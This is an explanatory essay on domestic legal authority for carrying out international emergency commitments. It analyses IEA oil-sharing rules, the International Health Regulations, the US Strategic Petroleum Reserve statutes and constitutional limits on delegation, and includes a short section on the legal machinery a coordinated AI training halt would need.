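# Domestic legal authority to carry out international emergency commitments

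## How an international decision becomes an order at home

Governments sometimes promise one another to act together in an emergency, for instance by selling oil from their reserves when supplies fail or by checking travellers when a disease spreads. An international body may decide that an emergency has begun, but it cannot give orders to an oil company or an airport, because companies answer to the law of the country where they operate. Each government has to turn the decision into an order under its own law. Its domestic legal authority consists of the powers that let its officials do this. Without those powers, a government may be unable to keep its promise even if it intends to.

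Most experience with turning international emergency decisions into domestic orders comes from oil and public health. Since 2026 the problem has also come up for artificial intelligence (AI), where people inside the leading companies have asked governments to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

### What the oil treaty requires

Sixteen countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in November 1974, after the Arab oil embargo of 1973–1974. According to the IEA's official *History of the International Energy Agency* (1994), European governments had accepted a recommendation to hold emergency stocks but had not fully followed it, and they had lacked the political will to activate an existing oil-sharing scheme. The founders therefore wrote the main duties into a treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (IEP Agreement, cited here in its February 2022 version).

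Some of its duties apply all the time. Each member must hold emergency reserves, at first equal to 60 days of net oil imports, and in November 1976 the IEA decided to raise the requirement to 90 days. Each member must also have a programme for cutting oil consumption ready "at all times", and take whatever measures it needs to share oil with other members.

The members' emergency duties begin when the group has lost, or will probably lose, oil supplies equal to 7 per cent of its normal consumption. Each member must then cut its own consumption by 7 per cent and share the available oil. If the loss reaches 12 per cent, the required cut rises to 10 per cent. A separate rule covers a single country that loses more than 7 per cent, as the target of an embargo might.

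The IEA's staff, the Secretariat, starts the process by finding that a threshold has been or will be reached. A committee of officials then has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report. The Governing Board, on which every member government sits, must meet within 48 hours of that report. Unless it votes otherwise within another 48 hours, the measures stand and members have 15 days to carry them out, which makes at most 23 days from finding to action. The founders wanted the system to run unless a large majority stopped it, and stopping the measures after a group-wide finding takes at least 23 of the 30 countries in the 2022 voting table, holding 60 per cent of the weighted votes.

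By 1994 nobody had ever activated it. Members had come to prefer a more flexible procedure, adopted by the Board in 1984 and described in the second volume of the IEA's history. Under this procedure, every member undertakes to help restore the balance between supply and demand but chooses how to do so, and those that release stocks do so "by national decision". An agreed stock release or equivalent measure is called a collective action. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six, the largest being the release of 400 million barrels that members agreed to in March 2026. Countries normally contribute in proportion to their share of the members' oil consumption.

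Under Article 52 of the IEA treaty, decisions of the Governing Board bind members, but recommendations do not. The Board can decide by majority how to apply duties already in the treaty. A decision that creates a new duty needs unanimity, although an abstention does not block it. The 1991 plan for the Gulf War, which put 2.5 million barrels of oil a day on the market, required unanimity.

An international agreement called a "decision" is not always legally binding. In 1977 ministers adopted a "decision" on energy policy but recorded that it created no legally binding commitments. In 1980 the Board agreed on measures with the understanding that no government need change its laws or regulations, and that each would instead use political influence on the companies. Such a commitment is easier to reach, but if a company refuses, officials can only try to persuade it.

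### What the health regulations require

The International Health Regulations (2005), or IHR, are binding rules on the international spread of disease, with 196 states as parties. States must build the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks, and must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that might become an international emergency. The formal emergency begins when WHO's Director-General, advised by outside experts, declares a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

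At that point the IHR work differently from the oil treaty. After a PHEIC declaration, WHO recommends health measures to its member states, but the IHR define these temporary recommendations as non-binding advice. They expire after three months unless WHO extends them. According to New Vision, a Ugandan newspaper, WHO has no authority to compel countries, which keep the right to make their own health laws.

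The binding duties in the IHR mostly concern preparation and information, and the declaration itself obliges no government to close a border or quarantine a ship. A national statute that lets officials act only when "an international obligation" requires it would therefore probably never apply after a WHO recommendation. The flexible IEA procedure could cause a similar problem, since a country that chooses its own contribution may struggle to show that the treaty required that particular release.

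Article 4 of the IHR, in the amended text that the Council of the EU reproduces, requires each state to name the authorities responsible for carrying out health measures in its territory. Amendments in force since September 2025 add a National IHR Authority to "coordinate" implementation, according to a WHO circular to governments (WHO, 2025). Coordinating does not include giving orders, so the power to close a port must still come from national law. Eleven states rejected these amendments, according to New Vision, and remain under the earlier text.

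### Why a binding decision may bind no company

Article 66 of the IEP Agreement obliges each member to take "the necessary measures, including any necessary legislative measures", to implement the treaty and the Governing Board's decisions. The IHR impose this duty less directly. Article 59 presumes that states will adjust their laws and administration in time. A state that cannot do so fully may declare this to the Director-General, as WHO (2024) reminded governments when it notified them of the latest amendments.

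A government cannot use gaps in its own law to excuse a failure to meet its treaty commitments. Signatories of the IEP Agreement could do so at first, because they applied the treaty provisionally and only as far as their legislation allowed. They lost that defence once the treaty entered into force for them. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out the same defence for all treaties.

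But states owe these duties to each other. If a parliament never passes the law, other governments have grounds to complain, while the oil company can carry on as before. Two separate obstacles keep an international decision from binding a company.

Whether a treaty becomes part of national law depends on the country's legal system. In dualist systems, such as those of the United Kingdom and New Zealand, national courts cannot enforce a treaty until parliament passes a statute to implement it. In monist systems, of which the Netherlands is the usual example, a treaty enters national law once the state has joined it, and courts can apply any provision that is precise enough. The United States mixes the two approaches. Its constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but courts directly apply only self-executing treaties, which work without further legislation, and the Supreme Court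 has read that category narrowly.

The other obstacle is that a treaty may contain no rule for companies to obey. The IEP Agreement would not bind companies even under the most monist constitution, because all its duties fall on governments, the IEA and the IEA's organs. The IEA regards the treaty as not self-executing, citing its wording, the arrangement for provisional application and Article 66.

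A country overcomes both obstacles by passing implementing legislation, a national law that gives officials the powers and duties they need to carry out the commitment. New Zealand's *International Energy Agreement Act 1976* is an early example. It reproduces the treaty in a schedule and defines the agreement to include "any amendment", so that the Act also covers later changes to the treaty.

For emergencies the important kind of implementing law is standby authority: a power that the legislature enacts in advance and that officials may use only when a stated emergency occurs. The event or decision that unlocks it is the trigger. Often the law also demands a finding, a formal statement by an official, frequently the president, that the conditions in the statute are met. (The IEA Secretariat's "finding" is an international act, and in most countries it unlocks nothing by itself.)

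Congress passed the US Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 (EPCA) partly to carry out the IEP Agreement. The act is best known for creating the Strategic Petroleum Reserve (SPR), the government's oil stock. Selling that oil (a drawdown) is comparatively simple because the government owns it. The IEA's *United States' legislation on oil security* also describes a power over private firms, in section 251. The president may issue a rule directing companies that produce, transport, refine, distribute or store petroleum to do what he thinks necessary to meet the treaty's oil-sharing duties. Before the rule takes effect, he must find that the country needs it to fulfil its obligations, and send Congress both the rule and the finding. The rule lapses within 12 months.

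In a severe shortage, the Secretariat would make its finding in Paris, the Governing Board would let the measures stand, and the United States would owe other countries oil. A refinery in Texas would still not have to do anything until the president had made his own finding and issued his rule.

It is harder to establish how many members could complete such a chain. In 1994 the IEA reported that all of them had the necessary legislation, but it relied on what the members told it. The US case suggests some caution, because the treaty requires every member to keep a programme for cutting consumption ready, yet EPCA contains no nationwide power to restrain demand and leaves that to the individual states. The treaty does allow a country to use surplus reserves instead, so the United States may be able to comply without the power, provided it has a surplus at the time.

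An international promise to release oil is also harder to carry out when private companies hold the oil. Some governments own their emergency stocks, and some entrust them to a separate agency, which EU law calls a central stockholding entity. Many rely on obligated industry stocks, which companies must hold by law and may sell when the government lowers the obligation. Governments that rely on industry stocks are largely making promises about what private companies will do.

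### A halt to AI training

An AI training halt would be an order, coordinated among states, to stop training runs of AI models above a stated size or capability. A training run is the long computation, usually on thousands of specialised chips, in which a developer builds a model from data. No states have made an agreement for such a halt, so no body like the Governing Board can declare one and no provision like Article 66 obliges parliaments to prepare for one.

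On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and warned that AI might be close to being able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

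In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that those who signed included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down now. They also said that competitive pressure would keep any company from acting alone. Experts who spoke to Nolan said the companies wanted a neutral party that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

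The statement is vague about what the governance tools would be. They would almost certainly have to include standby authority, because even under a verified agreement between the United States and another country, a company would be free to continue its training run until some national official could lawfully order it to stop.

### Five questions for any such law

Five questions bring out most of what matters in a law of this kind:

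1. Who pulls the trigger?
2. Whom does the order bind?
3. What can it command?
4. How fast does it work?
5. How long does the power last?

In a hypothetical case, four countries that share a river sign a flood treaty. A joint commission may declare a flood emergency by majority vote, and each country must then make its dams hold back water. In one country, private electricity companies own most of the dams, and parliament passes a Flood Storage Act in a dry year.

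The act is triggered only when the water minister signs a finding that the commission has declared an emergency and that the river at the border has risen above six metres. Parliament could have let the commission's vote alone trigger the act, which would have saved time and removed the risk that a minister would be reluctant to sign. But that would have given an outside body control over a domestic power, which some constitutions restrict. In the United States, for example, the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to hand its lawmaking power to others without guiding standards.

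The minister's order binds every operator of a dam above a stated size, whether public, private or foreign-owned. The minister can use it to require operators to store water up to each dam's safe limit and to report levels every hour, and it carries a daily fine. The order cannot make them empty a reservoir in advance, so the minister cannot act on a forecast of heavy rain until the river has risen. The act also has no provision on competition law, so companies that meet to decide which of them will cut electricity output may be breaking that law. A careful drafter would have added an antitrust defense, a statutory protection for competitors who cooperate in ways the government has approved.

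The minister can sign the order on the day of the vote, and operators must comply within six hours. This is fast enough, because the flood takes three days to travel from the border to the capital. If parliament, worried about power cuts, had insisted on approving each order before it took effect, with up to 48 hours to decide, its vote could have taken most of the warning time.

Each order lapses after 14 days, and the minister may renew it once. The act also has a sunset clause, which ends the power itself after ten years unless parliament renews it. The treaty has no end date. If parliament does not renew the act and the river rises in the eleventh year, the commission can still vote and the country will still owe its neighbours the storage, but the minister will only be able to ask the dam companies to provide it.

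## Writing the trigger, with the US oil reserve as the model

In the flood example, the minister could act only after signing a finding, and the wording of the statute determined which floods counted. The US law on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve works the same way, and presidents have used it repeatedly. The GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, reported that the Department of Energy had released more than 500 million barrels since 1985. Wars and other emergencies accounted for more than half of the oil released through 2025.

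Section 161 of EPCA governs these releases. It begins by allowing the energy secretary to draw down and sell oil from the reserve only as the section provides.

### What the president must find

Under section 161(d) (*Drawdown and sale of petroleum products* in the U.S. Code), the secretary may not sell oil until the president has found that either a "severe energy supply interruption" or an obligation of the United States under the international energy program requires it. "International energy program" is EPCA's name for the 1974 IEP Agreement.

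The Department of Energy's *Statutory Authority for an SPR Drawdown* reproduces the definition of a severe interruption. The president must determine that a national energy shortage is, or is likely to become, an emergency of significant scope and duration, and that it may do major harm to national safety or the economy. The shortage must also come from an interruption in petroleum supplies, sabotage or an act of God. In 1982 the definition mentioned only interruptions in imported supplies, but it now covers domestic ones too.

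In 1992 Congress added a price test, in section 161(d)(2). It is easy to misread this as an extra hurdle, but it is an alternative way to meet the definition. The law treats a severe interruption as existing if the president determines three things:

- there is an emergency and a significant reduction in supply, of significant scope and duration;
- the emergency has caused a severe increase in petroleum prices;
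- the price increase is likely to do major harm to the national economy.

The price test does not require a national shortage or any particular cause, so it can cover a war abroad that raises the price of oil in the United States while American refineries still have all the oil they need. But high prices alone are not enough, because the president must also identify a real loss of supply.

Once the president has made a finding under section 161(d), the section does not limit how many barrels can be sold or for how long, and it does not require a minimum stock to remain. The president does not need Congress's approval and does not have to sell anything. The Department of Justice stressed in *Legal Authorities Available to the President* (1982), a memorandum written for Congress, that the president's power to use the reserve for treaty obligations was discretionary. The United States could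 therefore owe other countries a release of oil while no domestic law required the president to order it.

### Limited drawdowns and tests

For lesser shortages, section 161(h) provides a second power with much tighter limits. The president must find that some circumstance outside section 161(d) is, or is likely to become, a domestic or international shortage "of significant scope or duration". (A severe interruption must be significant in both scope and duration.) The president must also find that a release would directly and significantly reduce the harm. The energy secretary must find that the release will not impair the country's ability to meet its IEP obligations, and the defense secretary must find that it will not impair national security.

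Even then, the secretary may release no more than 30 million barrels for each shortage, over no more than 60 days. The secretary may not start a release if the reserve holds fewer than 252.4 million barrels, and may not draw it below that level.

Congress cut this floor from 500 million barrels to 450 million in 2016, to 350 million and then 340 million in early 2018, and to 252.4 million in November 2021. The IEA's summary of US law still gives 340 million, and mistakenly gives the same number as the limit on each release. The Department of Energy's extract gives the current floor but leaves out the findings by the two secretaries. Official summaries go out of date, so anyone relying on a standby authority should read the current code and its amendment notes.

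Section 161(g) lets the secretary run tests of up to 5 million barrels, normally after giving Congress 14 days' notice. Reuters' *How have US presidents tapped strategic petroleum reserves during war?* (2026) describes a test sale of 3.9 million barrels that the government ordered in October 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

In these tests, the secretary may not sell oil for less than 95 per cent of the estimated price of comparable crude in the same area. The IEA's summary gives this as a rule for all sales, but the statute limits it to sales "under this subsection", meaning test sales. In an emergency the secretary must sell at public sale to the highest qualified bidder, and can cancel an offer if the bids look too low. A fixed floor could hinder a sale meant to bring prices down.

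Before 2000 the secretary could instead allocate the oil among buyers and set its price by rule, but Congress replaced that power with the auction. An auction is simpler to run, but it gives the government little control over where the oil goes, so the United States helps its allies by adding oil to the market rather than by sending it to the country with the largest shortage. Bidders may also decline to buy. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered the sale of 34 million barrels, but only about half sold.

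According to the IEA, the Energy Department's sales procedures ensure that oil begins to flow within 13 days of the president's finding, just inside the 15 days that the treaty gives members to carry out emergency measures. Section 161 itself contains no deadline.

### Whether a coordinated release is an obligation

Biden made the March 2022 finding in *Memorandum for the Secretary of Energy*, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The memorandum begins with the war and describes energy shortages "of significant scope and duration" and a substantial rise in oil prices that threatened to slow US economic growth. These facts closely match the price test, but the finding relies on the other ground, that US obligations under the international energy program required a drawdown and sale. The memorandum directs the secretary to sell to the highest qualified bidder. It does not cite an article of the treaty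 or a decision of the Governing Board, or specify a number of barrels.

There are good reasons to doubt that the United States had an obligation to sell. The treaty's emergency duties start at a 7 per cent loss of supply, and the flexible procedure lets each country choose its own contribution. If a country may contribute by cutting consumption, it is hard to argue that the agreement requires it to sell oil.

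EPCA's definitions make the argument even harder. The Justice Department noted in 1982 that EPCA defines the international energy program as the 1974 agreement, including later changes only if they are technical or add members. Congress did not intend to authorise action under future substantive amendments. A Board decision, not an amendment, created the flexible procedure in 1984, so the definition does not clearly exclude it. But a president who relies on the procedure has to show that the duty comes from the 1974 text.

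The best argument that a Board decision can create "obligations" in EPCA's sense starts from Article 66 of the treaty, which requires members to implement the Board's decisions as well as the treaty itself. The Department of Justice suggested in a footnote that a unanimous decision requiring specific actions would arguably create such obligations, but added that the point was open to debate. The United States would have to agree to any such decision, so the treaty could not force a sale on an unwilling president.

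The words "requiring specific actions" are crucial. In December 1981 the Board unanimously adopted a decision on supply disruptions below the 7 per cent threshold, and the United States recorded its understanding that the decision did not commit members to particular measures. The Justice Department concluded that the decision obliged members only to consult one another. By the same reasoning, a collective action creates an obligation to sell only if the Board requires each member to release a stated volume. If members only announce what they plan to contribute, there is probably no obligation in EPCA's sense.

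Energy Secretary Chris Wright's account of the March 2026 agreement leaves it unclear whether the United States already had a duty to release oil. Rigzone's *DOE Continues ‘Swift Execution' of 172MM Barrel SPR Exchange* quotes his statement that 32 countries had unanimously agreed to "President Trump's request" for a coordinated release. A country can be bound by an agreement it asked for, but a request is weak evidence that a duty already existed.

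The 2022 finding was therefore defensible, but a finding of a severe interruption, using the price test, would probably have been safer. The choice may not have mattered much, because the Justice Department expected courts to defer heavily to a president's view of what the IEP requires. Even so, if governments expect to act through political agreements, the trigger in a new law should refer to the agreement itself, for instance "a coordinated action agreed by the Governing Board", whether or not it is legally binding. The law could still require a presidential finding before any domestic action.

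### The legal basis of the 2026 release

The US share of the March 2026 collective action was 172 million barrels, about 41 per cent of the oil then in the reserve. On 11 March Wright said that President Trump had "authorized" the Department of Energy to release it. Reuters reported the release as a sale, but two days later the department's *Energy Department Initiates Strategic Petroleum Reserve Emergency Exchange* (2026) invited companies to bid for the first 86 million barrels as an exchange. In an exchange, a company borrows oil and later returns it with extra barrels as a premium.

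The change caused confusion. Natter's *U.S. clarifies 172 MMbbl SPR release will be oil exchange* (2026) reported that some traders had expected an outright sale, while a Department of Energy spokesman said an exchange had been the plan all along. The department did use exchanges, and its *Exchange of up to 86 Million Barrels of Crude Oil* (2026) lists contracts with eight companies by 20 March for 45.2 million barrels in total. Shell took the most, 16.2 million.

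Section 161(d) requires a finding for a "drawdown and sale", but the Energy Department treats an exchange differently. According to the IEA's summary, section 159 of EPCA lets the secretary acquire oil for the reserve "by purchase, exchange, or otherwise". If a company borrows 100 barrels and returns 125, the department can regard the transaction as acquiring 125 barrels in exchange for 100. Employ America's *Trade the SPR Save the SPR* likewise describes the 2026 deliveries, which the media had called releases, as a form of acquisition.

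The official announcements fit this reading. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Issues RFP to Advance President Trump’s 172-Million-Barrel Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, from June, and *The United States Energy Department Continues Execution of Strategic Reserve Release Commitments* (2026), from September, the department relied on its "exchange authority". Both also mention "emergency authorities" without saying which, and neither cites a presidential finding or a section of EPCA. Most likely, the release rests on the power to acquire oil by exchange, and the president made no finding under section 161(d). Trump's authorisation on 11 March is not evidence of one, since a president can approve a release without determining that the statutory conditions are met.

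Whether the law allows an exchange on this scale is less certain. According to the IEA's summary, section 154(f) makes section 161 the exclusive authority for releasing oil from the reserve and prohibits releases for any other purpose. On a plain reading, oil that leaves a storage cavern has been released, even if other oil replaces it a year later. Section 161(g) also expressly permits the secretary to "exchange" oil in a test of up to 5 million barrels. That permission would be odd if the secretary could already exchange any amount.

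The department would presumably answer that Congress attached the finding to "drawdown and sale", and that it mentioned exchanges explicitly in section 161(g), where it meant to cover them too. The department also had a power to acquire oil by exchange, and that power must have some effect. These arguments are reasonable for a small loan to a refinery but weaker for a loan of 172 million barrels in response to a war, because Congress wrote the finding for that situation. A court may never decide the question, since the companies that receive the oil have no reason to sue.

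The department probably chose an exchange because it made the reserve easier to refill, rather than because a finding was out of reach. The war had cut supply and raised prices, so a president could very likely have met the price test. Reuters noted that little oil had gone back into the reserve after the 180-million-barrel sale of 2022, because Congress has to provide the money. An exchange needs no new money. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards Contracts from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026), dated 29 October, announced the last awards and said that companies would return more than 216 million barrels, starting early in 2027.

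But an exchange works only if companies want to borrow. In May, nine companies took 53.3 million of the 92.5 million barrels on offer, or about 58 per cent, according to IENE's *US to Loan 53.3 Million Barrels of Oil from Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026). The department offered another 40 million in June, yet the total it reported awarding was still "more than 133 million" in late September. An auction also depends on demand, as the 1991 sale showed, but its buyers do not have to replace the oil later.

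The 2026 release shows how officials can avoid a trigger by choosing a different kind of transaction. A legislature that wants a finding before any large release should require one whenever oil is removed from the reserve, whatever the type of contract. It could then explicitly exempt small, short-term loans.

### Was a limited drawdown still lawful in October 2026?

Suppose the reserve holds 284 million barrels in early October 2026. This is close to the 282 million we get from published figures by subtracting the 133 million awarded by September from the 415 million held in March. A new, smaller shortage begins, and the president wants to use section 161(h).

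The reserve holds 284 million barrels. Under the 340-million-barrel floor in the IEA's summary, the secretary could not sell any oil. The current floor is 252.4 million barrels, which leaves 31.6 million to spare, so the limit of 30 million barrels per shortage is reached first. The secretary may release the full 30 million, leaving 254 million, if the president and the two secretaries make their findings and the sale ends within 60 days.

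The answer changes once companies collect the last of the 172 million barrels. The awards of 29 October cover more than 40 million barrels, and taking 40 million from 284 million leaves 244 million. That is 8.4 million below the floor, so the secretary could not begin a limited drawdown until companies had returned at least that much. Releasing a full 30 million would require a reserve of 282.4 million, or 38.4 million barrels of returns.

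The floor applies only to drawdowns under section 161(h), so the exchange contracts do not themselves break it, and it does not restrict a full drawdown under section 161(d). With 244 million barrels left, a president could lawfully sell the whole reserve after finding a severe interruption, but none of it after finding a moderate shortage.

A real case of the smaller kind came in October 2026, when the department authorised an emergency exchange after a hurricane disrupted supplies in the Gulf. It announced the exchange on 8 October in *Energy Department Authorizes Strategic Petroleum Reserve Exchange to Address Supply Disruptions* (2026). BIC Magazine's *DOE authorizes 4 million barrels of emergency oil for hurricane recovery* reported that ExxonMobil and BP could each take up to 2 million barrels and would return them with a premium in 2027. A limited drawdown would have needed findings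 by the president and two cabinet members, but the department could lend the oil on its own authority.

### Ordering companies to send oil abroad

Selling from the reserve puts oil on the market but does not send it to a particular country. Section 251 of EPCA lets the president do that by issuing a rule to private oil companies. The rule can set both the amounts and the prices. It can cover oil produced in the United States or on its way there or to another country, as long as a company under US jurisdiction owns or controls it.

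The conditions are correspondingly strict. Congress must have received the rule and the finding, and an "international energy supply emergency" must be in effect, which means the president has determined that the treaty requires the United States to allocate oil to other members. Each determination lasts at most 90 days, but the president can make a new one. The IEA must also have activated its own oil-sharing system, which requires a loss of at least 7 per cent of supply.

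Congress added the last two conditions in 1982. Some had argued that the Governing Board could start oil sharing in a smaller crisis, using its general power to adopt emergency measures by unanimous vote, and that US officials and companies could then rely on EPCA. Senator James McClure, who proposed the change, said it would stop future administrations, other members and the IEA from misreading the law in this way. The amendment also restricted the antitrust defense for companies that share oil voluntarily.

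As a result, a stock release under the flexible procedure does not trigger section 251, and no event had triggered it by 1994. If the IEA's sharing system did start, the Justice Department thought the president could order shipments abroad and also require companies at home to share the losses, so that those that sent oil abroad were not at a disadvantage to competitors that kept theirs.

Section 251 also contains outdated references. The president's rule must, as far as practicable, serve objectives listed in another statute, but the authority under that statute expired in 1981. The section also exempts shipments from an export restriction that Congress repealed in 2015. Neither reference is likely to stop a president from acting, but lawyers would have to work out during the emergency what they now mean.

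### How other statutes set their triggers

The 1982 memorandum came from a similar worry about what the president could do in a crisis. In the Energy Emergency Preparedness Act of that year, Congress told the attorney general to describe every power available in a petroleum shortage and the conditions for using each one. The Department of Justice sorted the powers into those for war and declared emergencies, those that depended on activation of the IEA system, and those for less severe events. The department warned that the powers overlapped and did not fit neatly into these groups. The table shows some of the triggers as they stood in 1982.

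| Power | Condition for using it | Role of the IEA agreement |
|---|---|---|
| EPCA section 161: sell oil from the reserve | Severe energy supply interruption, or an IEP obligation | One of two grounds |
| EPCA section 251: order companies to allocate oil abroad | Finding that IEP obligations require it | Sharing system must be active |
| Emergency Energy Conservation Act: set targets for cutting energy use | Severe interruption that exists or is imminent, or an IEP obligation | One of two grounds |
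| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA): control property in which foreigners have an interest | Declared national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat, wholly or largely from abroad | None |
| Trade Expansion Act section 232: restrict imports | Finding that imports threaten national security | None |
| Federal Power Act section 202(c): order temporary electricity connections and supplies | Emergency, with the response left to the Energy Department's judgment | None |

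The same phrase could mean different things in different laws. A "severe energy supply interruption" under the 1979 conservation act could involve any source of energy, while EPCA's definition at the time focused on imported petroleum. A failure in the coal supply might have allowed the president to set conservation targets but not to sell oil from the reserve. A drafter who borrows a familiar term should also copy its definition, or say that the new law defines it differently.

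The list has also shrunk since 1982, when EPCA still let the president prepare national plans for restricting energy use and, once both houses of Congress had approved them, put them into effect in an emergency or to meet IEP obligations. Congress repealed those provisions in 2000, which is why the United States now leaves such measures to the states.

Triggers based on domestic conditions have the advantage that the president can use them without an IEA decision. For example, the president could sell reserve oil if a loss of 5 per cent of world supply pushed US prices up sharply. A trigger that depends on the IEA makes it easier to coordinate with other countries and harder for a president to invent an emergency, but it fails if governments decide to cooperate by a different procedure from the one in the statute.

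The Justice Department concluded that the president could not use IEEPA, a broader law that gives extensive control over foreign-linked property in a national emergency, solely to carry out an IEA decision to share oil in a shortage below 7 per cent. Section 251 limits IEEPA here by saying that officials have no other authority to require companies to allocate oil abroad for the purpose of meeting IEP obligations. If the Board decided on oil sharing in a 5 per cent shortage, the president could sell from the reserve but could not, for that reason alone, order a private refiner to ship its own oil to Japan.

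## Checking the trigger against the constitution

Under EPCA's triggers, the president makes the final decision. A legislature that wanted faster action could remove that step and require companies to act as soon as the international body decides. Opponents of such a law would say that it gives lawmaking power to people voters cannot remove.

### The objection

Americans can vote out members of Congress who pass a bad law, but they cannot vote out the IEA's Governing Board, where the United States is one of 32 members, or the Director-General of WHO. In July 2022 Oklahoma Attorney General John O'Connor attacked a federal health rule for relying on WHO, a body "not elected by, or accountable to, the American people".

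In US constitutional law, the objection takes two forms. The first is based on the nondelegation doctrine, which comes from Article I's grant of all federal legislative power to Congress. The second is based on Article II, which requires the president and two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. If an international body can add duties to an existing treaty by vote, and US courts enforce them, the treaty has in effect changed without that approval.

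### What US courts do with an international decision

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) concerned José Medellín, a Mexican national whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder. Officials had not told him of his treaty right to contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled that 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín, were entitled to a review of their convictions. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum telling state courts to give effect to the judgment, but the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals refused to do so.

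The Supreme Court ruled six to three for Texas. The majority accepted that the United States owed Mexico compliance under international law. But under the UN Charter each member only "undertakes to comply" with ICJ judgments, which Chief Justice John Roberts read as a promise that the political branches would act later. Only Congress could make that promise binding on Texas courts. The president's memorandum could not, because the president alone cannot give domestic force to a treaty that is not self-executing. Congress passed no statute, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

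Under the ruling, if Congress had never enacted section 251, a president could not order a refiner to ship oil abroad merely by citing a Governing Board decision.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a treaty that Congress had implemented. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It banned the pesticide methyl bromide in developed countries from 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, including 7,659 tonnes of new production, and agreed that governments should take existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permitted the full 7,659 tonnes, although US stocks were probably at least as large as the whole allowance. The Natural Resources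 Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the Clean Air Act required the EPA to act consistently with the Protocol, and therefore with the parties' decisions.

The court disagreed, holding that the decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that if they were, Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or authorised treaty amendments without the Senate. He avoided that problem by reading the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiating with each other. He imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, whose parties later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. He thought nobody would believe that this agreement had changed US law.

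The ruling is narrow. Judge Harry Edwards, concurring, stressed that the Protocol had left the conditions for exemptions blank, so the parties were not interpreting existing treaty text. The court also left the statute in place, choosing the constitutionally safer reading of its unclear language. If Congress clearly gave an international decision domestic force, a court could not avoid the constitutional question in the same way.

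In Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a lawyer who had advised the US delegation in 2003 and 2004 criticised the ruling. He argued that a decision could bind the United States internationally even if US courts could not enforce it, and said he had never heard anyone suggest the decisions had no legal force. This seems right, and *Medellín* later treated an ICJ judgment as binding internationally but not enforceable in US courts.

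The Clean Air Act clearly refers to future international decisions in one place. It defines the Protocol to include "adjustments", which the parties can adopt without ratification to change the schedule for phasing out a chemical. Both sides agreed that the decisions on methyl bromide were not adjustments, so the court did not rule on whether this arrangement was valid. After the parties used an adjustment in 1997 to ban methyl bromide, Congress passed its own statute, which tied the US schedule to the Protocol "as in effect on October 21, 1998". Because the date was fixed, Congress knew exactly what it was enacting. Drafters can fix definitions and formulas in the same way, but they cannot fix the date of a future emergency.

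### How much power Congress may hand over

When Congress gives a power to the president or an agency, courts ask whether it supplied an "intelligible principle", meaning a policy to follow and limits to stay within. The test dates from 1928 and is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down delegations to the executive for lack of guidance in only two cases, both from 1935. One concerned a power to ban shipments of oil pumped in excess of state quotas.

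The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed the test by six votes to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises services for poor and rural customers, at a rate the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets each quarter using projections from a private non-profit company. Opponents argued that Congress had given the FCC too much power and that the FCC had given the company too much.

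Justice Elena Kagan rejected both arguments. Congress had told the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount, which ruled out collecting too much as well as too little, and had specified whom the fund should help and what kinds of service it could cover. The company could only make recommendations. It did not matter that the FCC rarely changed them, because they could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". By the same logic, a president who approved every IEA decision put to him would still be making the decision himself.

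The analogy is imperfect because the FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget, whereas no US official controls the IEA or WHO. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court objected to giving power to private persons whose interests are often "adverse to the interests of others". That could describe foreign governments that want American oil, although they are not private persons. A court would probably care more about genuine US approval where foreign governments are involved.

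Letting an international decision take effect by silent approval is legally risky. Under the FCC's rules, its published rate is "deemed approved" after 14 days, and opponents said this let the company's figures take effect by default. Kagan answered that the FCC had already reviewed the figures and set the rate before the 14 days began. If an IEA decision bound US companies unless the president objected within 48 hours, no US official would have reviewed it before the 48 hours began, so the law would be harder to defend.

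Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in a concurrence no other justice joined, wrote that the nondelegation doctrine plays an "even more limited role" in national security and foreign policy. He noted that Congress gave the president standby authority as early as 1794, when it let him impose embargoes whenever he thought public safety required it. This supports giving the president broad emergency powers, but it does not show that Congress may give them to a foreign body.

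### Emergency statutes after the tariff case

A delegation can be valid and still cover less than the president claims. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear statutory language before they accept that Congress gave the executive a power of great economic and political significance.

On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits, then imposed duties of at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs, and the six justices in the majority noted that no president had used it to impose them in half a century.

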